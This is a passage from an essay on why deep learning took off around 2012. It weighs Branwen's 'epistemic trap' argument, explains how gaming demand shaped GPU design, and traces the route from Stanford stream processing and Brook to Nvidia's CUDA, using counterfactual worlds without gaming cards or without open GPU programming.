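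Karpathy draws a broader lesson in *nature of progress in deep learning*, a post about the re-run. LeCun in 1989 would have recognised AlexNet's design and training method, so Karpathy gives most of the credit to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster, hard drives bigger and image search possible, and who built Mechanical Turk and CUDA. He says AlexNet's builders did the "final assembly". He finds it hard to name any single thing that would have brought AlexNet forward by ten years.

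### Trial and error

Unlike anyone in 1989, Karpathy knew in advance which changes were likely to work. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft for a 2019 newsletter, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen makes an argument that depends on this difference.

Branwen concedes that, with the right techniques, someone could have given an impressive demonstration of neural networks on the supercomputers of some years earlier, and that a successful demonstration would have justified the investment. But nobody had the right techniques, and finding them meant training many unsuccessful networks on the same expensive machines. No one would pay for those failures without a successful demonstration.

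No one would pay because neural networks looked bad at small sizes. When computers are weak and datasets small, researchers get better results by building knowledge of the problem into the program by hand, as NEC's team did with its image features. A general method that has to learn everything from examples does worst at this stage. It then attracts little money, which helps to keep its results poor. After a few decades, hardly anyone takes forecasts of its future seriously. Branwen calls this an "epistemic trap". Dotan and Milli describe the reverse process after 2012, when the success of deep networks led the field to judge methods more by how they performed with plenty of data and computing power, the conditions that suit deep networks best.

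On this account, falling prices ended the trap. Once training was so cheap that "near-zero funding sufficed" for repeated failure, somebody found the recipe, and the results justified larger datasets and machines. By then the hardware could do far more than anyone had used it for, so progress looked sudden. Branwen thinks the field had always had enough good ideas but lacked results that could separate them from the rest.

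In a year, one gaming card could have trained the best version of the Swiss digit network about 75 times, while the CPU in the same computer could have trained it only twice. Someone who gets two attempts a year will not explore much. Hinton has said that in 2009 he told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards, then asked the company for a free one and was refused. His group got cards anyway, but a supercomputer would have been harder to get.

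If Branwen is right, Case A depends on how much computing power a small group with an unfashionable method could buy out of its ordinary budget, not on how much existed in 2012. Google's 16,000 CPU cores and the national supercomputers matter only if their owners would have let such a group run dozens of failed experiments on them. Otherwise the revival has to wait until some other hardware gets as cheap as a gaming card was. The revival has better prospects in Case B, where the cards exist but are hard to program, because runs stay cheap and only the programming takes longer.

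Branwen's own writing suggests the wait might not be very long. In his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he recalls that Hans Moravec and others had estimated decades earlier, from the steady general improvement in computers, that computing would be cheap enough for primitive systems in the 2010s. On that view, gaming cards would be the form that an expected improvement happened to take. But a forecast that spans a whole decade is easy to get right, and this one may have held partly because of the gaming cards.

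One weakness of the argument is that it rests on a single history, which would fit almost any story in which neural networks succeed once hardware gets cheap. Nobody has counted the failed runs before AlexNet, since researchers seldom publish them, so "many" could mean dozens or thousands. The order of events is also partly wrong, because Branwen expects good results to justify building datasets, but Li built ImageNet first and for other reasons.

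A more serious problem is that rich laboratories can also pay for research that might fail. Bell Labs hired LeCun in 1988 and his networks were reading cheques by the mid-1990s, so neural networks had some funding even in their bad years. Microsoft was paying people to train them on graphics cards before CUDA existed. In 2012, months before AlexNet won, Google devoted 16,000 cores to a network that nobody had shown to be useful. Google may be weaker evidence, because by then companies had seen the speech results from Toronto and Microsoft, which ran on GPUs and so would be missing from Case A. That objection doesn't apply to Bell Labs or the early work at Microsoft. The trap was probably real for university groups, but easier for companies to escape than Branwen allows.

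### What experiments have cost since

Researchers have lately tried to measure how much new methods depend on computing power for experiments, mostly because governments are considering limits on AI chips. The studies cover language models and people who already believe in the approach, so they are only indirect evidence about the years before 2012. But they test two of Branwen's assumptions, that finding good methods takes a lot of computing power and that small experiments don't show which methods are good.

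In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations behind two openly released language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the computation used in the experiments that introduced each one. A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible amount. Researchers could have developed about half without ever using more than eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs, and about half with no more computation than it took to train the 2019 model GPT-2.

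This counts against Branwen less than it seems to, because eight H100s are a great deal of hardware by the standards of 2010. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At peak speed, that would take two years on the GTX 280 gaming card and twelve on the Core i7-960 CPU, the two late-2000s chips compared earlier. Barnett also counted only published experiments, and he warns that this misses a potentially large amount of failed and preliminary work, which is what Branwen's argument is about. On the other side, Barnett says that people short of computing power would learn to manage with less.

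The second assumption holds up better. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for those gains in small models by removing one improvement at a time. The changes they tested added up to less than a factor of ten, and they estimated that other changes in the literature contributed less than another factor of ten. Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with size. They found the Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Extrapolated to the computing that leading models used in 2017, the factor was about 77. An experimenter with a small machine would have seen a useful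 improvement but had little reason to suspect how much larger it would become. ReLU in Karpathy's small network is an extreme example of the same pattern.

Other evidence suggests that experimenters with little computing power could still make progress. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) divides improvements to language models into those that need a lot of computing to help and those that don't. The first kind brought larger gains, but the second kind brought enough that progress could continue even if computing power stopped growing. The experiments used networks of about 50 and 110 million weights, which are small by today's standards and about the size of AlexNet.

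Computing power and algorithms have improved together, which makes it difficult to say how much one has caused the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation used for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, and the efficiency of algorithms two- to sixfold. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that growing computing budgets, more than the passing of time, explain most of the measured progress in algorithms.

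That matters for Case A because they cite Hernandez and Brown's finding that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with a forty-fourth of the computation. Researchers found those savings over seven years of experiments on GPUs. In a world without gaming cards, they would probably have found them later because their machines would have been slower, so ordinary processors might not have caught up as soon as the figure suggests.

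## What did video games ask of graphics chips?

In Case A, the world with no mass market for 3D games, some other industry has to supply the chips, so it matters how much of a gaming card's design came from games in particular. Neural networks and drawing moving 3D scenes both require many multiplications and additions that can run in parallel, and memory fast enough to supply the data.

### How a chip draws a frame

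A 3D game stores every object as a mesh of triangles, with textures to wrap around them. Thirty or sixty times a second, the graphics chip turns these into a frame, a still picture that fills the screen. Engineers call the steps in this process the graphics pipeline.

The chip begins with the corner points of the triangles, or vertices. It represents each vertex's position as four numbers (three coordinates and a 1) and multiplies them by a four-by-four matrix, which combines the object's movement with the camera's position and angle. This takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions. The chip then divides the result by the vertex's distance from the camera, which makes distant objects look smaller. Apart from the division, a neural network layer with four inputs and four neurons does the same arithmetic.

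Next the chip finds the pixels that each triangle covers. For each pixel it looks up one or more textures and adjusts the colour for the lights in the scene. Finally it compares the pixel's distance from the camera with the distance already stored for that spot. If something nearer is there, it throws the new pixel away. Otherwise it stores the new colour and distance.

Tim Sweeney (2006), in *The Next Mainstream Programming Language*, gave typical figures for games built on the Unreal Engine, which his company, Epic Games, licensed to other studios. The game ran at 30 frames a second on a screen of 1280 by 720 pixels, or about 920,000 in all. But the chip drew some 10 million pixels per frame, because objects overlap and each light or shadow can need another pass over the same pixels. The program for one pixel was about 100 instructions long, and an instruction could work on four numbers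 at once:

10 million pixels × 30 frames × 100 instructions × 4 numbers = 120 billion operations a second

If every instruction multiplies and adds, the total is 240 billion FLOP/s, and a game running at 60 frames a second needs twice as much. Sweeney estimated that about 500 billion FLOP/s was available for shading, which left room for processing vertices and for idle units. Everything else in the game, including the physics, used about 5.5 billion. Shading therefore took up about 99% of the arithmetic, though it was only 2% of the lines of code. Training a neural network also involves running a short program an enormous number of times.

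Drawing pixels also uses memory bandwidth. With the more precise colours that games were adopting by then, the colour and distance of one pixel took 12 bytes. Reading and rewriting both for 300 million pixels each second moves 7.2 billion bytes per second, not counting texture lookups.

Two properties of this work shaped the chips. First, each pixel's colour can be calculated without knowing its neighbour's, so the programmer writes a program that draws one pixel and the GPU runs many copies of it at once, as Nickolls and Dally (2010) explain in *The GPU Computing Era*. Second, players need the whole frame on time but don't care when any particular pixel is ready, so the designers could let single calculations run slowly if that let the chip complete more of them overall.

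### From workstations to PC cards

The pipeline is older than PC games. Evans and Sutherland, founded in 1968, built multi-rack 3D graphics machines for customers such as makers of flight simulators. In 1981, Jim Clark and Marc Hannah at Stanford developed the Geometry Engine, which did the calculations on vertices, as the industry analyst Jon Peddie (2017) recounts in *How Did We Ever Live without GPUs?*. Clark then founded Silicon Graphics (SGI), whose expensive workstations became the standard machines for 3D work. Graphics cards in ordinary PCs of the period could do little more than copy flat rectangles to the screen.

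In the mid-1990s, consoles such as the Sony PlayStation created a mass market for 3D games, and more than 60 companies set out to bring 3D to the PC. Nvidia, founded in 1993, was one of them. Dally, Keckler and Kirk (2021), in *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*, write that SGI's machines inspired Nvidia's founders. They reasoned that as chips gained transistors, a workstation's pipeline would fit on a card gamers could afford.

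Nickolls and Dally list the transistor counts of the chips that followed. The last column shows how much control game developers had over each chip.

| Year | Nvidia chip | Transistors | What a developer could program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | RIVA 128 | 3 million | nothing |
| 1999 | GeForce 256 | 25 million | settings only |
| 2001 | GeForce 3 | 60 million | vertices |
| 2002 | GeForce FX | 125 million | vertices and pixels |
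| 2004 | GeForce 6800 | 222 million | vertices and pixels |
| 2006 | GeForce 8800 | 681 million | every shader, on one kind of processor |

The RIVA 128 drew pixels with fixed circuits and left the vertices to the CPU, which limited the number of triangles in a scene. Developers wanted more detailed scenes, so Nvidia moved the vertex calculations onto the GeForce 256. By Nickolls and Dally's account, that chip had nearly every feature of the best workstation pipelines of its day. The game developer Tim Sweeney boasted, in an essay quoted in Slashdot's *Tim Sweeney On Programming Languages*, that games had created a market for $100 chips that outperformed $100,000 SGI workstations. He had reason to exaggerate, and a card also needs a PC around it, but the gap would be huge even if the true ratio was a hundred instead of a thousand.

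The GeForce 256 could multiply a matrix by a list of numbers, but only a four-by-four matrix, and only to place vertices. Its pixel circuits worked in whole numbers. These limits made it impractical for training neural networks.

### Shaders and the look of a game

Fixed circuits limited every game to the same set of effects. In a paper on the GeForce 3, Nvidia complained that developers ended up with "the same generic look and feel" as a result. The new chip let them write their own vertex shaders, which could morph one shape into another or make fog thicken near the ground.

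In *A User-Programmable Vertex Engine*, Lindholm, Kilgard and Moreton (2001) explain that a vertex shader could work only on a stream of independent vertices. This restriction let the hardware keep working on several vertices at once without any effort from the programmer. CUDA later used the same approach, in which the programmer describes what one thread (one running copy of the program) does and the chip runs thousands of them.

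Graphics chips might not have become programmable. John Montrym and Henry Moreton of Nvidia, in *GeForce4* (2002), describe "a fork in the road" in 2001. Until then, games had looked better each year mainly because the chips painted more pixels, each one simple. Chip makers could continue that way by putting a large, fast memory inside the chip, or they could use programs to compute better pixels. Montrym and Moreton judged that the built-in memory would cost too much and still be too small to hold a whole scene. Nvidia chose programs, and added circuits that discarded hidden pixels early because each pixel now took more work to colour. If chip makers had chosen built-in memory instead, gamers would still have bought fast cards every year, but the cards would have been of little use for neural networks.

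### Floating-point pixels

The next change was in the precision of colour values. Graphics chips had stored a pixel's red, green and blue as eight bits each, which gives 256 levels from black to full brightness. In 2000 John Carmack, the programmer behind Quake III, called for more precision. According to GameSpot's *Carmack Looks To 64-Bit Future*, new effects calculated a pixel's colour in many steps, and the chip rounded the result after each one, so after enough steps smooth shading broke up into visible bands.

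The hardware's range was also too small. In a copy of the note on Overclockers UK, Carmack points out that light is "completely unbounded", but the hardware could not store anything brighter than 1. Suppose two lamps each light a wall with a brightness of 0.8, and the wall reflects half the light. The wall's brightness should be half of 1.6, or 0.8, but the hardware cut the sum to 1 before halving it and got 0.5.

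Both faults would have caused problems for neural networks. With 256 levels between 0 and 1, neighbouring values are about 0.004 apart, so a training step that adds 0.001 to a weight leaves it unchanged. Even 24-bit floating-point numbers later proved too coarse for Steinkraus's digit reader.

Carmack asked for 16-bit floating-point colours, with one bit for the sign, ten for the digits and five for the scale. The chip makers went further. ATI's Radeon 9700 used 24 bits for its pixel programs in 2002, and Nvidia's GeForce FX used 32. Nickolls and Dally say that floating point helped with scenes that contained both very bright and very dark areas, and that it made programming simpler. They add that accurate rounding stopped the edges of moving shapes from sparkling. (Carmack's format did reach neural networks eventually. Nvidia's Pascal chips of 2016 did 16-bit arithmetic twice as fast as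 32-bit, and Dally and colleagues say it is accurate enough for most deep learning.)

By 2004, the GeForce 6 series could do 108 billion FLOP/s, compared with 8 billion for a CPU of the time. Steinkraus's group got a speed-up of at most 3.3 times from a card of this series, far below the theoretical thirteenfold advantage. A pixel program could read only textures and values passed down from the vertices, and could write only to its own position in the image, which was enough for games.

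In Case B, a chip maker could have refused to publish tools for scientists, but it could hardly have closed off the shaders that scientists used instead, because game developers wanted programmable pixels and floating-point numbers for their own purposes.

### One processor for every job

Until late 2006, PC graphics chips had separate processors for vertices and pixels, usually about one vertex processor for every three pixel processors. *NVIDIA Tesla* (Lindholm, Nickolls and colleagues, 2008) describes how this wasted capacity. When a scene had large triangles, the pixel processors were busy and the vertex processors mostly idle. With small triangles it was the other way round. Microsoft was about to make the balance even harder by adding another kind of shader, which worked on whole triangles, to DirectX, the software through which Windows games control the graphics card. SIGGRAPH's *The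 Eras of GPU Development* (2025) credits Microsoft with driving most of the changes from one era of GPUs to the next.

Chip designers then replaced separate vertex and pixel processors with a single kind that could run any shader. Microsoft's Xbox 360 console had an early version in 2005, and Nvidia's G80, the chip in the GeForce 8800, followed in November 2006. A matrix product written as a pixel program had made little use of the separate vertex processors, but on the G80 it could use the whole array of processors.

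Nvidia also changed how many numbers each processor handled at a time. Older processors handled four, which suits a colour (red, green, blue and transparency) or a position. But shaders had grown longer and less regular, and Lindholm and colleagues write that it was becoming difficult to keep even two of the four places full. So each of the G80's processors handled one number per instruction, and programmers no longer had to pack data into fours, as the early neural network programs had done.

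Nvidia designed the G80 for computing as well as games. It developed the chip's graphics features alongside the new version of DirectX and its computing features alongside CUDA, and Dally had been advising the company since 2003 on ideas from his Stanford research. Still, the unified processor solved a problem that games had, and Lindholm and colleagues write that its generality "opened the door" to computing on GPUs.

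### Why the design suits matrix multiplication

The G80's 128 arithmetic units were divided into 16 groups of eight. Each group ran the same instruction for 32 threads at a time, which took its eight units four clock cycles. In a game, the 32 threads might process eight squares of four neighbouring pixels, with one thread per pixel.

Sharing instructions saves a lot of hardware and energy because arithmetic accounts for only a small part of what a calculation uses. Keckler (2011), of Nvidia, estimated that an Intel CPU used 1,700 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP, while a GPU of the generation that trained AlexNet used 225. By the same estimates, the arithmetic itself took about 25 picojoules, roughly a tenth of the GPU's total and less than a fiftieth of the CPU's.

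A group slows down when its threads need different instructions. If half of the 32 pixels are in shadow and need their own instructions, the group runs the two sets of instructions in turn, and some of its units idle each time. Matrix multiplication avoids this because every thread does the same multiplications and additions on different numbers.

A fetch from a graphics card's main memory can take hundreds of cycles. CPUs avoid most of these waits by keeping recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, but a game's textures were far too large for any cache Nvidia could practically build. Montrym and Moreton designed their cache to hold what the chip needed 80 to 90% of the time, "not 99.9%". When the data wasn't in the cache, the chip switched to other threads while it waited.

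Each group in the G80 kept 768 threads ready, in 24 sets of 32, so the whole chip had 12,288. One instruction occupied the group for four cycles, so while one set waited for a fetch, running a single instruction for each of the other 23 took 92 cycles. If each set had five instructions to run before its next fetch, the group could cover a delay of 460 cycles without losing time. This works only if the program has thousands of independent calculations to do. A network layer with 1,000 neurons and a batch of 100 examples has 100,000 outputs, which the chip can calculate independently.

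Threads hide the delay of each fetch, but they cannot increase the amount of data that arrives per second, so graphics cards also had wide connections to their memory. The fastest G80 card, the GeForce 8800 Ultra, used 384 pins to reach six sets of memory chips at once, for a peak of 104 billion bytes a second. The GeForce 3 Ti 500 of 2001 reached 8 billion, according to LSU's *Case Study* (2010). Bandwidth grew partly because of the effort to smooth jagged edges. Storing 16 samples of colour and distance for every pixel of a 1600 by 1200 frame takes 368 million bytes, and the card has to fill that space again for each frame. Neural networks need this bandwidth most when the batches are small.

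### What the older customers would have bought

None of these features is specific to games. Flight simulators, and workstations on which engineers rotate models of aircraft, also have to draw millions of independent pixels on time. Montrym and Moreton write that "supercomputer techniques apply" to graphics memory, and they list hiding delays among those techniques. A graphics company could therefore have arrived at a similar design without games, though it is harder to say when, and at what price.

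Film studios wanted programmable, floating-point pixels long before gamers did. RenderMan, the shading language associated with Pixar, dates from around 1990, and its only number type is floating point. Carmack was partly trying to close the gap between games and films like Pixar's. But studios could wait for each frame, and RenderMan programs could run to thousands of lines, so studios did this work in software and had little need for a chip that could finish a frame in a thirtieth of a second.

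SGI's engineers tried to bring such programs to the hardware they already had. Peercy, Olano and colleagues, in *Interactive Multi-Pass Programmable Shading* (2000), treated the graphics pipeline as a general parallel computer and translated each shader into a series of drawing commands. Oh and Jung used much the same approach for their neural network four years later. Marc Olano's *Multi-Pass RenderMan* (2002) showed how this worked by breaking down a shader that draws a star and coloured bands on a beach ball. The shader needed more than eighty passes, not counting the lighting. Olano had to run it on a software simulation of a graphics system because no hardware then on sale did most of its work in floating point. Engineers had designed machines that did, such as PixelFlow, but none had reached the market.

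This is probably the best evidence about Case A. Most accounts of how games drove the GPU come from Nvidia's engineers, who might be expected to flatter their customers, but Olano worked for the company that Nvidia was displacing. People in the professional market understood exactly what was missing and had prototypes of it, but that market hadn't produced a floating-point card by the time ATI sold one to gamers.

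Professional users would probably have got programmable chips without games. Peddie calls a 1986 Texas Instruments chip the first truly programmable graphics device, and notes that 3Dlabs, known mainly for professional cards, introduced a programmable geometry processor in 1999, two years before the GeForce 3. Professional users would probably have got floating-point pixels too, but some years later than they did, perhaps in the mid to late 2000s.

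The price and pace are more doubtful. Nvidia's transistor counts rose more than 200-fold between 1997 and 2006. Had they doubled every two years, the pace usually quoted for the chip industry, they would have risen about 23-fold, and the chip of 2006 would have matched the GeForce 3 of 2001. This comparison is unfair to professional chips, because Nvidia's 1997 chip, the RIVA 128, was small and cheap, and an engineering firm would have paid for a bigger one from the start. But Lindholm and colleagues say that GPU performance on this kind of work had doubled every 12 to 18 months, "pulled by the insatiable demands of the 3D game market", and nothing suggests that flight simulators created similar demand.

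Falling transistor prices would have helped professional buyers too, since Nvidia's founders were counting on that trend before they had any gamers as customers. So Case A probably still contains something like a G80 by around 2010, inside a workstation that costs as much as a car. A well-funded laboratory might have owned one, and a graduate student like Krizhevsky would have had to book time on it.

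## What did scientific computing and public research add?

The two GTX 580 cards that trained AlexNet had several abilities that games had not required. They could run programs written in a version of C, without drawing commands. A program could read and write anywhere in the card's memory, and its threads could share data through a small, fast memory on the chip. Each card could access the other's memory directly. Most of these abilities came from research on computing outside games, partly funded by US government agencies, and from Nvidia's decision to sell graphics chips to scientists.

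### Streams and kernels

Bill Dally's group at Stanford developed stream processing to do more arithmetic with fewer memory accesses. *Programmable Stream Processors* (Kapasi, Rixner and colleagues, 2003) explains it with a program that compresses video. The programmer arranges the data in streams, which are sequences of similar items, here squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The programmer also writes kernels, small programs that do the same thing to every item. One kernel splits each square into six smaller blocks, four for brightness and two for colour, and passes them on as new streams to the kernels that compress them. Because a kernel can use only the data in its own streams, the chip can work on many squares at once without checking whether one depends on another.

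This restriction also reduces data movement, which by then could use far more energy than the arithmetic itself. In *Merrimac* (2003), Dally, Hanrahan and colleagues calculated that more than 200 arithmetic units for 64-bit numbers would fit on a chip that cost under $100 to make. One operation used about 50 picojoules. Fetching its three numbers from across the chip used about 1,000, while fetching them from nearby used about 10. A stream processor therefore keeps a kernel's intermediate results beside the arithmetic units and the streams in a larger memory elsewhere on the chip, and uses main memory only for the rest. In the video program, 98.7% of data accesses stayed beside the arithmetic units and only 0.21% went off the chip.

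A neural network layer fits this scheme fairly well. The layer is the kernel and the examples in a batch are the stream, but every copy of the kernel also needs the weights, which may not fit on the chip.

Stanford received a prototype stream processor, called Imagine, in April 2002. Its 48 arithmetic units had a peak speed of 11.8 billion FLOP/s. According to the project's web page, *Imagine*, its funders were the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funding agency, and the chip makers Intel and Texas Instruments. Dally's group put the speed of Nvidia's GeForce FX, a gaming chip of about the same age, at 100 billion FLOP/s. The GeForce FX had 125 million transistors and Imagine had 21 million. Without designing for gamers, a university group had reached about an eighth of the gaming chip's speed with about a sixth of its transistors.

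Merrimac, the next project, was meant to become a supercomputer. The group planned a chip that would do 128 billion FLOP/s on 64-bit numbers and cost about $200 to make. Machines would range from a $20,000 workstation to a $20 million system with thousands of chips. DARPA and the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons funded the work. In 2003 Merrimac existed only as a design and a simulation, in which three scientific programs ran at 18% to 52% of peak speed. The prices covered only parts and assumed orders in the thousands. They left out the cost of designing the chip, which is the cost per chip that rises most when the market is small.

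### From Merrimac to Brook

Merrimac needed a programming language, so the group added streams and kernels to C and called it Brook. In the same department, a few people in the computer graphics laboratory had been trying since about 2000 to use gaming cards for other work. Ian Buck, a graduate student there who co-wrote the Merrimac paper, told The Next Platform that the team was bound to stay small because hardly anyone knew both computer graphics and a subject like molecular dynamics.

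A gaming card already behaved much like a stream processor. A pixel shader applies the same operations to each pixel independently of its neighbours, which makes it a kernel, and a texture can hold a stream. So Buck and his colleagues rewrote Brook to run on gaming cards. The programmer copied data into streams, called a kernel like any C function, and copied the results out. Brook turned the kernel into a shader and issued the drawing commands.

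Buck, Foley and colleagues (2004), in *Brook for GPUs*, tested Brook on five programs. One multiplied a matrix by a list of numbers, which is what a neural network layer does with one example. The Brook versions ran about as fast as handwritten shaders and up to seven times faster than CPU programs. Brook hid the drawing from programmers, but a kernel could still contain only what the shading languages allowed (Stanford University Graphics Lab, *Brook Language*).

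The Stanford University Graphics Lab lists DARPA, the Department of Energy, IBM, Sony, and the two leading makers of gaming cards, ATI and Nvidia, as sponsors of Brook for GPUs. Buck also held an Nvidia fellowship. He joined the company in 2004 and led the development of CUDA, while Dally was advising the engineers who designed the G80, the first chip to run CUDA.

Dally and Hanrahan have since written that government-funded academic research "directly led" to GPU computing. They ran much of that research, so they have a stake in the claim, but the same few people were involved in every step from Imagine to CUDA. Their account explains well how the cards became programmable, but it explains much less about why they were fast and cheap, since the arithmetic units, the 32-bit pixels and most of the memory bandwidth were there for games.

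### A matrix product before and after CUDA

Buck recalls that his group "effectively tricked" the GPU into multiplying matrices by drawing a triangle, much as Oh and Jung had done with a rectangle. A layer of 1,000 neurons and a batch of 100 examples required a picture of 1,000 by 100 pixels.

This was awkward, and it also limited what programs could do. NVIDIA's white paper on the Fermi chips lists among the drawbacks that a program could not freely read and write memory, so one that needed a result in a different place had to draw again. Dally and colleagues remember "pages of inscrutable shader code".

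With CUDA, programmers no longer had to describe a calculation as drawing a picture. *The GPU Computing Era* gives the example of a routine that multiplies each number in one list by a constant and adds the result to the matching number in another. Training does this when it adds a small step to every weight. In ordinary C, a loop goes through the list one number at a time. CUDA keeps the same line of arithmetic but replaces the loop with threads, each of which works out its own position in the list and handles only that position. For a million weights, one call launches 3,907 blocks of 256 threads.

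A matrix product can work the same way, with one thread for each of the 100,000 outputs. This simple version is slow because data can't be fetched fast enough, which is why the shared memory on the chip mattered. The G80 could do 346 billion FLOP/s and fetch 86 billion bytes a second, so it had to do about four FLOP per byte fetched to reach its peak speed. A thread that fetches two 4-byte numbers for every multiplication and addition does only a quarter of a FLOP per byte, which limits the chip to 6% of its peak.

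With shared memory, a block of 256 threads can fetch a tile of 16 by 16 numbers from each matrix and use every number 16 times. The two tiles take up 2,048 bytes, and multiplying them takes 8,192 FLOP (16 × 16 × 16 multiplications and as many additions), or four per byte. In principle, tiling makes the product sixteen times faster on the same chip. A shader had only the texture cache for this reuse, and the programmer could not control what the cache kept.

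Most researchers never had to write the tiled version. Buck says Nvidia started a library team at the same time as CUDA, and programmers could soon call a tuned matrix product with one line. He also resisted the academic temptation to invent a new language. In Computer Weekly's *CUDA at 20* (2026), he says the aim was to take C and change it "as little as possible", because people in industry had told him they would rather lose some speed than learn something new.

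### What the scientists asked for

Nvidia kept adding features for scientific users after 2006, and neural networks needed only some of them.

| Feature | Nvidia chip and date | Use in training neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing any memory address | G80, November 2006 | made ordinary C programs possible |
| Shared memory on the chip | G80, November 2006 | made matrix products fast |
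| Standard floating-point arithmetic | G80, November 2006; newer standard in Fermi | useful, but small rounding differences do little harm |
| Double precision (64-bit numbers) | GT200, June 2008; eight times faster in Fermi | hardly any |
| General-purpose cache | Fermi, announced 2009 | saved programmers work |
| Error-correcting memory | Fermi, announced 2009 | hardly any |

When Nvidia unveiled Fermi, HPCwire's *NVIDIA Takes GPU Computing to the Next Level* described weak double precision and the lack of error correction as the two major limitations of GPUs for high-performance computing. Double-precision performance and error correction were the two features that mattered least to neural networks.

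A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits and a 64-bit number about sixteen. The extra digits matter in a long simulation because each step starts from the rounded result of the one before, so errors can build up. They matter less in training, where the next batch of examples tends to correct a weight that rounding has left slightly wrong. Training still needs some precision, and the 24 bits on ATI's card had been too few for the Microsoft group's digit reader in 2005. But 32 bits were enough, and gaming cards already had them. Using 64 bits would also have doubled the memory each weight took up, when AlexNet was already too big for one card.

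Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with the data so the chip can repair a single bit that flips by accident. NVIDIA lists medical imaging, financial options pricing and data centres with large numbers of GPUs as uses that need it. A flipped bit tends to do less harm in a game, where it may spoil one pixel for a thirtieth of a second, or in a neural network, where it spoils one weight among millions. NVIDIA disabled error correction on the gaming versions of Fermi and limited their double precision to a quarter of the chip's full rate, so AlexNet's cards did not have either feature in full.

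The cache was more useful. Some CUDA users had complained that their programs could not make good use of the shared memory, and had asked for a cache that worked automatically. The cache helped Cireşan's group in Switzerland, among others.

So the GeForce 8800 of November 2006 already had the contribution that neural networks could not easily have done without. Later chips could do more arithmetic, had more memory and were easier to program. If Nvidia had built no features for supercomputers after the 8800, deep learning would probably have lost very little technically. It might have lost more commercially, if scientific customers were what kept Nvidia interested in computing.

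### Whom CUDA was for

Nvidia announced CUDA in November 2006 and took it to scientists at that month's supercomputing conference, SC06. Understanding AI reports that Jensen Huang hoped for uses such as weather simulation and oil exploration, and was not thinking about neural networks in particular. Buck says the first users included oil and gas companies, the defence industry and scientific researchers. His motto was "Scientists first, programmers a very distant second."

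This is a little odd, because Buck, the chief designer of CUDA, was one of the three people who had trained the Microsoft group's digit reader. He knew from experience that a gaming card could train a neural network. But neural networks were unfashionable in computer science in 2006, and nobody could have built a business case on them.

Nvidia also had to teach people to use it. Most scientific programs were written in Fortran to run one thread at a time, while the G80 ran thousands. Nvidia's chief scientist, David Kirk, and Wen-mei Hwu of the University of Illinois developed a graduate course in parallel programming, which became a standard textbook. Nvidia also paid for CUDA centres at many universities. By early 2010, according to *The GPU Computing Era*, more than 300 universities taught CUDA and more than 180 million GPUs could run it. Most owners had presumably bought those GPUs for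 other purposes.

Even so, CUDA looked like a disappointment. Downloads peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years, Steven Witt wrote in a New Yorker passage quoted by Understanding AI. During those years, Cireşan's group set its records and Krizhevsky trained AlexNet. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since a research group may keep using a tool for years after installing it, and supercomputing centres were buying more GPUs over the same period. But the decline suggests that there were too few neural network researchers to show up in the figures. Nvidia had made CUDA for other users, and fewer of them had adopted it than the company hoped.

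Peddie (2026), in *CUDA turns 20, with 11 million developers*, describes how Nvidia marked the anniversary that November at SC26, part of the same conference series. Nvidia's list of CUDA's achievements includes AlexNet, the structure of the shell around HIV's genetic material, and AlphaFold, the protein-prediction system behind a Nobel Prize. Peddie remarks that Nvidia chose the examples to show CUDA's reach and that none of them measures its share of any field. The list also doesn't show what researchers would have used if CUDA had not existed.

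### How likely was Case B?

Nvidia could not have brought about Case B, the world of closed gaming cards, just by deciding against CUDA, because other people were working on the same problem.

GraphicSpeak's *2007* dates ATI's Stream Computing Initiative to 29 September 2006, some weeks before CUDA. ATI was after much the same customers as Nvidia. It showed a financial risk simulation that ran 16 times faster on its cards and a seismic study for the oil and gas industry that ran 20 times faster. Its programming interface, Close to Metal, let programmers use the chip's own instructions instead of drawing commands, but this was far harder than writing C. AMD, which bought ATI that autumn, then adopted Brook as the language for its cards, although Buck now worked for Nvidia, its main competitor. parallel-for's *Brook+ GPU* shows AMD's version, in which a programmer writes kernels over streams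 much as Buck's group had at Stanford.

Others were trying as well. At a military computing workshop, Mackenzie (2005) described a project to run the stream-processing software of a DARPA programme on GPUs. He listed three comparable tools, from Stanford, Nvidia and the University of Waterloo in Canada, where Michael McCool's group had published its language, Sh, in 2002. He also noted that GPU makers were already working on more general functions. A start-up called PeakStream sold software for programming GPUs, and by the end of the decade two platforms, OpenCL and Microsoft's DirectCompute, worked on any maker's cards.

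The rival cards were fast enough. In its preview of Fermi, The Tech Report estimated the chip's peak speed at about 1.5 trillion FLOP/s in single precision, roughly half that of ATI's Radeon HD 5870. But peak speeds overstated ATI's advantage. The previous Radeon had a similar lead in peak speed over the GTX 280, which was still faster in games.

One reason to think Nvidia's decision mattered anyway is that the alternatives were not fully independent of it. Nickolls and Dally write that OpenCL and DirectCompute were both "inspired by CUDA". They worked for Nvidia, but CUDA did come before both, and without it the shared platforms might have come later or been clumsier. ATI's own effort is harder to explain as imitation, since ATI announced first and had helped pay for Brook.

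The other reason is that Nvidia was more persistent. An article from the IEEE Computer Society recounts that AMD supported PeakStream but was distracted by other demands and moved on, while Nvidia committed heavily to CUDA in 2005. From 2008 to 2011, the neural network groups in Seoul, Stanford, Bonn, Innsbruck and Lugano all used CUDA, although ATI was selling cards that could do more arithmetic per second. The groups seem to have cared more about the tools than about peak speed.

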